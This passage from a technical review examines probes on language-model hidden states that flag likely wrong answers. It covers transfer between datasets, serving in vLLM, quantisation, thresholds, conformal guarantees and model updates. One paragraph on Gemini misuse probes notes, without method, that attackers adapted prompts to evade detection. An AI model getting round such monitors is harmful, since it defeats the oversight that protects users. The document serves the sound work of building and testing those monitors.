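Orgad and colleagues conclude from their results that language models encode several distinct notions of truth. In geometric terms, each kind of task would have its own direction in the hidden representation that separates right from wrong answers. Suppose that on a new task the two groups lie $d$ standard deviations apart, that the noise is equal in all directions, and that the old probe's direction makes an angle $\theta$ with the new one. The transferred AUROC is then

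$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d=2$, it is 0.92 at 0 degrees, 0.76 at 60, 0.50 at 90 and 0.24 at 120. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly always within three degrees of a right angle, so if tasks used unrelated directions, transfer between them should fail almost completely.

The evidence doesn't support that strict version. Probes on the mean hidden representation reached 0.640 across Srey and colleagues' tasks, and all six transfers in the Mistral table are above 0.5. Partly overlapping directions, with more overlap between similar tasks, would fit these results better. Ha and Vo also report that the hidden representations of factual questions and reading comprehension form clusters that lie close together, but this doesn't show which direction separates right answers from wrong ones in each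 task.

Even the weaker version is hard to confirm from transfer results, because a probe can fail on a new task that has the same error direction. In the earlier example of two activations with a correlation of 0.9, subtracting 0.9 times the second from the first cancelled their shared noise and gave an AUROC of 0.95. Suppose wrong answers change the activations in the same way on a new dataset, but the noise in the two activations is uncorrelated. The same subtraction then adds noise, and the AUROC falls to 0.70, below the 0.76 of the first activation alone.

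The geometric account is a plausible description of the pattern, but dataset artefacts and changes in noise could also produce much of it. Measuring the angle between the mean shifts of two tasks would distinguish these explanations better than reporting more AUROCs.

### Scores based on agreement between layers

One way to stop a probe from learning dataset-specific activations is to remove them from its input. Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026), in *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, apply a softmax to each layer's vector, so that its activations become a probability distribution $p_i$. They then compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between every ordered pair of layers,

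$$S_{ij}=\sum_k p_i(k)\log\frac{p_i(k)}{p_j(k)}.$$

The divergence between the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) is 0.37 in one direction and 0.51 in the other. A model with 32 layers gives a table of 1,024 divergences, compared with 4,096 activations in a single layer. Shuffling the activations in the same way at every layer would leave the table unchanged, so the table doesn't show which activations were large. Boosted decision trees use the table to predict whether the answer is correct.

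The next table gives the method's average advantage over a linear probe, in percentage points. The area under the precision-recall curve measures ranking, and one minus the mean squared error measures the quality of the predicted probabilities.

| Model | Ranking, same dataset | Ranking, new dataset | Probabilities, same dataset | Probabilities, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.80 | +2.86 | +4.88 | +21.02 |
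| Qwen3-14B | −1.37 | +0.95 | +1.52 | +4.35 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.72 | +1.35 | +3.38 | +4.28 |

The method ranks answers slightly worse than the probe on the same dataset and one to three points better on a new one. This gain is small compared with the usual drop in probe performance in transfer. The probabilities improve more, especially for Llama, but the comparison changes the classifier as well as the features, so boosted trees on the raw activations might also have given less extreme probabilities than a linear probe.

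Some results are hard to interpret. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the score was 55.0 after training on TriviaQA itself and 71.2 after training on film reviews, which suggests that chance or the choice of settings has a large effect. Badash and colleagues also compare their method with ACT-ViT, a larger network that takes the activations of all layers and tokens as input. ACT-ViT did better in three of the four transfers they list, but they took its scores from the ACT-ViT paper, so the conditions may not match exactly.

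### Adding features from the output

Output probabilities have the same meaning on every dataset, so adding them to the probe's input might help it transfer. Ha and Vo tested this in 36 transfers, using two models and two sets of three datasets. For multiple-choice questions, they added the sorted probabilities of the four options and their entropy.

They describe their results as inconclusive, but AUROC rose in 32 of the 36 transfers and accuracy in 33. On short answers, the average gain in AUROC was 0.058 for Llama 2 7B and 0.040 for Mistral-7B. On multiple choice, it was 0.006 for Llama and 0.025 for Mistral. AUROC rose most, from 0.659 to 0.776, for the Llama probe trained on both SQuAD and Winogrande and tested on TriviaQA.

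Ha and Vo were disappointed mainly by a second idea, which was to keep only the 300 activations most correlated with correctness. They expected the probe to rely more on the output features and so gain more from them. The gains followed the expected order in seven of nine transfers for three of the four combinations of model and question format, but in only three of nine for Llama on multiple choice. In that combination, a probe trained on SWAG, a test of common sense, gave the output features little weight.

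The experiment does not include a probe that uses only the output features. On a new task, such a probe might do as well as the combination, in which case the hidden representation would add nothing.

### Training on several datasets

A probe trained on many datasets can rely only on differences that help across most of them. Ha and Vo cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who trained on a wide range of tasks and reported decent transfer, but had to collect labels for all of them. Ha and Vo also try this on a small scale, training on two datasets and testing on a third.

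Training on both datasets gave almost exactly the same AUROC, on average, as the better of the two single-dataset probes, with differences ranging from −0.036 to +0.019. It was 0.044 better than the average of the two single-dataset probes. Since nobody knows in advance which single dataset will transfer better, combining them mostly protected against choosing a bad one.

Pooling datasets can also cause the problem seen with RAGTruth. If a model gets 10% of trivia questions and 60% of mathematics problems wrong, a probe trained on the pooled data can lower its loss by recognising mathematics. Sampling equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each dataset prevents this. Reporting the AUROC separately for each dataset shows whether the probe can distinguish right from wrong answers within a dataset.

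### Whether the layer transfers

A researcher who moves a probe to a new dataset also keeps the layer chosen on the old one, but the best layer can differ between datasets. In Mrykhin and Malykh's experiments, it was much closer to the output for medical questions than for trivia. The best layer also depends on the classifier. On RAGTruth, Dubanowska and colleagues got their best results for Mistral 7B from layer 17 with logistic regression and layer 24 with a random forest.

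A poor choice of layer doesn't explain most of the failed transfers, though. Ha and Vo used the same middle layer throughout, and with Mistral-7B, probes trained there on TriviaQA, SQuAD and Winogrande all had AUROCs above 0.82 on their own datasets. The layer therefore worked for all three tasks, but the rule the probe learned on TriviaQA did not transfer to Winogrande, where its AUROC was only 0.583.

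More specialised settings may transfer less well. Dubanowska and colleagues tested ReDeEP with Llama 3 8B on Dolly, another dataset of answers based on source texts. It scored 0.622 with settings tuned for Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. To test directly whether the choice of layer transfers, researchers could choose a layer on one dataset, train a new probe at that layer with labels from a second dataset, and compare it with a probe at the second dataset's best layer. Until someone runs that test, a middle layer is a reasonable default for a new task, but the probe itself usually needs new labels.

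## Running the estimate in deployment

A live system has to capture the activation, use the probe to turn it into a score and compare the score with a threshold while the user waits, whereas a researcher running a study can save activations and analyse them later. The system must then show the answer, withhold it or send it for checking. Each step can fail even if the probe did well on a benchmark.

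### Getting the activations

Users of a closed model get text and sometimes token probabilities, but no activations, so only the company that runs the model can probe its hidden representations. Everyone else needs an open-weight model on hardware they control.

Capturing activations is harder in a live system than in a study, because the programs that serve language models process many requests at once. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that runs probes inside one such program, vLLM. At each step, vLLM stacks tokens from different requests into one table of activations, with a row per token. One request might contribute 500 tokens of its prompt, while three others contribute one new token each. The tokens, and sometimes the requests, change from step to step, so the library has to work out each time which request each row belongs to. A mistake could give one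 user's answer a score computed from another user's.

The library also has to read the right vector. In vLLM's version of Llama, each layer returns two vectors, and the hidden representation is their sum. Code that reads only the first vector still produces a score, even though the probe was trained on the sum. To catch this error, Khatri runs the same prompt through vLLM and a standard research library and checks that the captured values agree to within 0.1%.

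The choice of token also affects when the estimate is available. A live system can't identify the answer's last token until the model stops, so it must keep the latest vector until then. A probe on the last prompt token can produce an estimate before the answer begins.

### Scoring without slowing the answer

*Undercurrent* can run a probe inline or in the background. An inline probe makes generation wait for its score and can stop the answer. A background probe lets generation continue, so its score may arrive too late to stop the answer.

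An inline probe needs a time limit and a rule for whether the answer continues unchecked or is stopped when the probe exceeds that limit. In vLLM, waiting for one request's probe also delays every other request in the same step. A command to stop an answer takes effect at least one token late.

The probe itself needs little computation. A linear probe on 4,096 activations takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations, compared with roughly 16 billion per token for an 8-billion-parameter model. Copying the vector out of the model and running the surrounding code can take longer than the arithmetic. Khatri attached eight small neural-network probes to GPT-2 on a laptop processor, and they added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the generation time.

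That share could be larger on a GPU, which generates tokens faster, but Khatri has not measured it. The library also requires vLLM to run without CUDA graphs, an optimisation that replays recorded GPU operations. Turning CUDA graphs off could slow generation more than the probe does.

If a background probe is slower than the model, the system must either discard some activations or slow down generation. Khatri tested a probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as GPT-2 needed per token. When the system discarded activations to keep generation at normal speed, the probe missed about half of all activations. When the system kept them all, throughput fell by 53%. Discarding activations also changes any score that averages over the whole answer.

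### Small numerical differences

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many requests a GPU processes together, so the same answer may have slightly different activations depending on how busy the server is.

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes under one combination of batch size and numerical precision and tested them under others. The probes ranked examples about as well as before, but two to nine times as many verdicts changed as the difference in accuracy suggested. For example, if 10 right verdicts out of 1,000 become wrong and 8 wrong ones become right, 18 verdicts have changed but accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points.

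*Grounding Probes* reports a larger effect. The AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16 when the researchers accidentally used different numerical precisions for fitting and running their probes during development. Fitting the probe on activations recorded from the live system's configuration avoids this problem.

### Compressed weights

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, but it also changes the activations. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested linear probes on 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The AUROC at the best layer was between 0.904 and 1.000. The whole experiment ran on a GPU with 8 gigabytes of memory.

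These results are weak evidence about a model's own errors, because the models only read answers supplied by the benchmarks, half of which were wrong by design. The perfect scores come from a synthetic dataset with 400 items but only 78 underlying facts, so many facts probably appear in both the training and the test data.

Sampling-based methods never exceeded 0.541 in the same experiment, but they could not have done well, because their samples depend only on the question and so can't distinguish a right supplied answer from a wrong one. Aiersilan did not test the uncompressed models, so the experiment doesn't establish how much quantisation affects a probe.

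*DECK* (2026) compares the 4-bit and 16-bit forms of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by passing the same 1,000 questions and responses through both. The last-layer vectors from the two forms had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, and probes fitted to each set of vectors gave about the same results. Quantisation therefore doesn't seem to have removed much information about errors.

Moving a probe from one version of a network to another is riskier than fitting a new probe. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.98, their difference is 20% as long as either vector. A change of that size could move many scores across a threshold.

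### Reading a second model's activations

Someone who uses a closed model can give its finished answer to an open model and read the open model's activations instead. *Grounding Probes* tests this for answers based on source texts. The open model processes the source, the question and the response without generating any text, and a logistic regression on its middle-layer activations predicts whether the response contains unsupported statements.

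Probes trained on 15,090 labelled responses from RAGTruth had an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 on the test responses, across four observer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Asking the same models directly worked much less well. The probability they gave to the answer "Yes, part of this is unsupported" had an AUROC of only 0.418 to 0.728, although the researchers tried just one prompt.

Part of the high AUROC comes from pooling responses from six models with different error rates. When AUROC was computed separately for each model's responses, the largest observer averaged 0.857, with 0.811 on GPT-4's responses. Leaving one model's responses out of training changed the AUROC by no more than about 0.02. The probe should therefore keep working if the closed model changes, as long as the new responses are similar enough to those in the training set.

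An observer takes more computation than a probe on the original model because it has to process the whole text. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, this took 60 milliseconds per response for the smallest observer and 198 for the largest. An observer also checks the response against a source in its input, whereas the original model's activations may reflect whether that model recalled a fact. Without a source, a small observer may not have learned the fact it needs to check the response.

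### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a service gives 100,000 answers and 5% are wrong. At the chosen threshold, its probe catches 80% of the 5,000 wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of the 95,000 right ones. That makes 4,000 correct flags and 9,500 false alarms, so only 30% of the 13,500 flagged answers are wrong. If the service withholds all of them, the error rate among the remaining answers falls from 5% to 1.2%, but users lose 9,500 right answers.

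The next table shows what the same probe would do at other error rates.

| Wrong answers | Flags | Flagged answers that are wrong | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,700 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 13,500 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 24,000 | 67% | 5.3% |

The AUROC could be identical in all three rows, because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. A probe can therefore look far more useful on a benchmark where half the answers are wrong than it will be in a service with few errors.

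The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If checking an answer costs $1, an undetected error costs $20 and a check always finds the error, checking is worthwhile when the probability of an error exceeds 1/20, or 5%. This rule requires calibrated probabilities, not just a good ranking of answers by uncertainty.

### When the error rate or the inputs change

A probe calibrated at one error rate gives wrong probabilities at another. Suppose the error rate rises from 5% to 20%, while the scores of right answers and of wrong answers each keep the same distribution. The odds of an error at every score then increase by the factor

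$$\frac{0.20/0.80}{0.05/0.95}=4.75.$$

When the probe gives an answer a 5% chance of being wrong, the actual chance is now 20%. To keep checking every answer with more than a 5% actual chance of being wrong, the service must lower the threshold on the probe's uncorrected estimate to about 1.1%.

*Grounding Probes* shows how much a probe's performance at a fixed threshold can vary between sets of responses. It reports F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors caught. At a threshold of 0.5, the largest observer's probe had an F1 of 0.763 on all the test responses, 35% of which contained unsupported statements. Its F1 was about 0.40 on the responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, only about 10% of which contained unsupported statements.

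A new threshold would probably recover only part of this loss. F1 falls when errors become rarer, even if the probe catches the same share of them and raises false alarms at the same rate. For the probe in the table above, F1 is 0.73 at an error rate of 20% and 0.43 at 5%.

The odds formula doesn't work if the inputs change in a way that moves the scores themselves. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, in which a harmful passage may be a small part of the text. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much. The researchers instead changed how the probe combines tokens, for example by taking the highest score instead of an average. This helped with long prompts, but prompts that attackers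 kept adapting to evade detection remained a problem.

Detecting such changes requires labels for a sample of live answers. Labelling only flagged answers reveals false alarms but not missed errors, so the sample must include unflagged ones. In the service with a 5% error rate, 1,000 random unflagged answers would contain about 12 errors. That is too few to estimate the rate of missed errors precisely but enough to notice a large increase.

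### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, even if the scores are poorly calibrated. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models by sampling several candidate answers and returning a set of them that should contain a right answer with a chosen probability.

Suppose the target is 90% and there are 99 labelled questions. For each question, the researcher records the lowest uncertainty score among the correct candidates. The threshold is the 90th smallest of these scores. For a new question, the system returns every candidate whose score is at or below the threshold.

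The right candidate's score for the new question is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among all the scores. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being in the first 90 places, which puts the right candidate in the set. In general, for a target error rate $\alpha$,

$$P(\text{the set contains a right answer})\ge 1-\alpha.$$

This argument assumes that the labelled and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. A new topic or group of users can break this assumption.

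The guarantee is also only an average over all questions. If 90% of questions are easy and the other 10% are hard, coverage is 90% overall even when the sets contain a right answer for 96% of the easy questions and only 36% of the hard ones.

Sampling also limits the error rate the method can guarantee, because the set can't contain a right answer that the model never produced. If none of the sampled answers is right for 150 of 1,000 labelled questions, the method can't usefully guarantee an error rate below about 15%.

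Wang, Kuang and colleagues compute the uncertainty score partly from hidden representations. At each layer $\ell$, they use the model's own output layer to turn the hidden representation into next-token probabilities. They then measure how much the question $x$ makes the answer $y$ more predictable:

$$I_\ell=H_\ell(y\mid\varnothing)-H_\ell(y\mid x).$$

Here $H_\ell$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the answer's tokens, and $\varnothing$ means the model doesn't see the question. The method sums $I_\ell$ over all layers and rescales the result across the candidates. The final score gives equal weight to this value and to the share of samples that agree on the answer.

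The method met its target error rates when the labelled and new questions came from the same set of exam questions. With a target of 10%, its answer sets lacked a right answer 8.7% of the time. When the labelled questions came from one subject and the new ones from another, its answer sets lacked a right answer 11.9% of the time, compared with 14.4% for a method based on outputs. They were also smaller, averaging 1.80 answers compared with 2.17 for the output-based method.

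Wang, Kuang and colleagues make clear that a better score does not restore the guarantee when the subject changes. Half of their score comes from agreement between samples, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the hidden representations. The method also needed 50 samples per question in this test, which removes much of the usual saving in computation.

The same reasoning can set a threshold for flagging single answers. With 99 answers known to be wrong, a threshold at their 20th lowest uncertainty score has at least an 80% chance of catching a new wrong answer. This holds even if errors become more common, as long as the new wrong answers resemble the old ones. The guarantee doesn't limit the number of false alarms.

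### Checking only the doubtful answers

A system can set two thresholds on the probe's score and send the cases in between, where the probe is least certain, to a slower check. Kramár and colleagues tested this for detecting misuse. Their system accepted requests that scored below the lower threshold, treated those above the upper threshold as attacks, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, to classify the rest.

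Combining the probe with the language model gave a lower error rate than using either alone, although the error bars were wide, and sent only 8% of cases to the language model. The probe used less than a ten-thousandth of the language model's computation. Google DeepMind has since deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini.

An uncertainty probe could work the same way, with a search, a second model or a person checking the answers it flags. In the example with 100,000 answers, that would mean 13,500 checks. If the checker recognised 90% of the errors it received, the system would catch 72% of all errors, because the probe flags only 80% of them.

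Replacing one score with another can cause problems. *Grounding Probes* first scored responses with a detector that reads only the text, then used the probe's score for the uncertain ones. This improved the AUROC by 0.019 to 0.029 but lowered the best F1 by 0.026 to 0.042, because one threshold didn't suit both sets of scores. Averaging the two scores for every response worked better. The Gemini system avoids this problem because its second model returns a decision instead of a score.

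### Long answers

A single uncertainty score is of little use for an answer with many claims. If each of 30 claims has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the answer has a 79% chance of containing at least one error. A detector for long answers therefore needs to score claims separately.

In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) tested probes on long answers from open-weight models with up to 405 billion parameters. The probes performed about as well as methods that sample several answers, while using up to 100 times less computation.

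Srey and colleagues tested whether probes trained on short benchmark answers would work on long texts without new labels. They trained linear probes on seven benchmarks and had three models write about 500 subjects, including people, cities, films and inventions. One language model split the texts into claims, and another labelled each one as true or false.

The best benchmark-trained probes needed only one text and were broadly competitive with methods that sampled five. They were among the best methods on average for Qwen3-8B, but for Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, scores that needed no training were often as good or better. Performance was modest overall, and some probes were close to chance in some domains.

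Srey and colleagues therefore recommend starting with these probes and adapting them with labels from the intended use. A live system would also need to split each text into claims. If it uses another language model for this, as they did, that step could take far more computation than the probe.

### After a model update

Fine-tuning can change a probe's scores. It also changes the model's answers, so old correctness labels may no longer apply. Refitting a probe on the model's own answers requires generating and labelling new answers, then choosing the layer and threshold again.

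Using an observer avoids much of this work when only the answering model changes. If the observer changes, its probe must be refitted, but the labelled responses remain valid. In *Grounding Probes*, fitting a probe to 15,090 such responses took 14 to 50 minutes, depending on the observer.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests a way to reuse a probe on another model. The method describes each hidden representation by its similarity to those of a fixed set of anchor inputs, and the probe uses only these similarities. If the new model's representations were a rotated copy of the old ones, every activation could change while the similarities stayed the same. Real models differ in more complicated ways, so the method can only work approximately.

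In one test, researchers fitted probes on competition mathematics problems and applied them to school mathematics problems. When the model stayed the same, a standard probe had an AUROC of 0.630 and an anchored probe had 0.753. When the model changed as well, the anchored probe's AUROC was still 0.074 higher than the standard probe's on the original model. The anchored probe needs no labels for the new data, but it needs the new model's activations, so it doesn't help users of closed models.

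### A short checking procedure

Before relying on a probe, its operator can run five checks:

1. **Compare it with the output.** Train a classifier on token probabilities and simple features of the text, using the same labelled answers. Keep the probe only if it improves on this baseline or replaces a slower method.
2. **Choose the layer on held-out answers.** Choose the token the same way, and measure the final AUROC on a third split.
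3. **Test it on another dataset.** A labelled sample of real requests is best. Calculate the AUROC separately for each task.
4. **Check calibration at the expected error rate.** Compare predicted and actual errors, and count the false alarms and missed errors at the chosen threshold.
5. **Repeat the checks after each model change.** Do the same after changing the numerical precision, prompt template or serving program. If only the precision or serving program has changed, running a fixed set of saved answers through both versions quickly shows how many verdicts differ.
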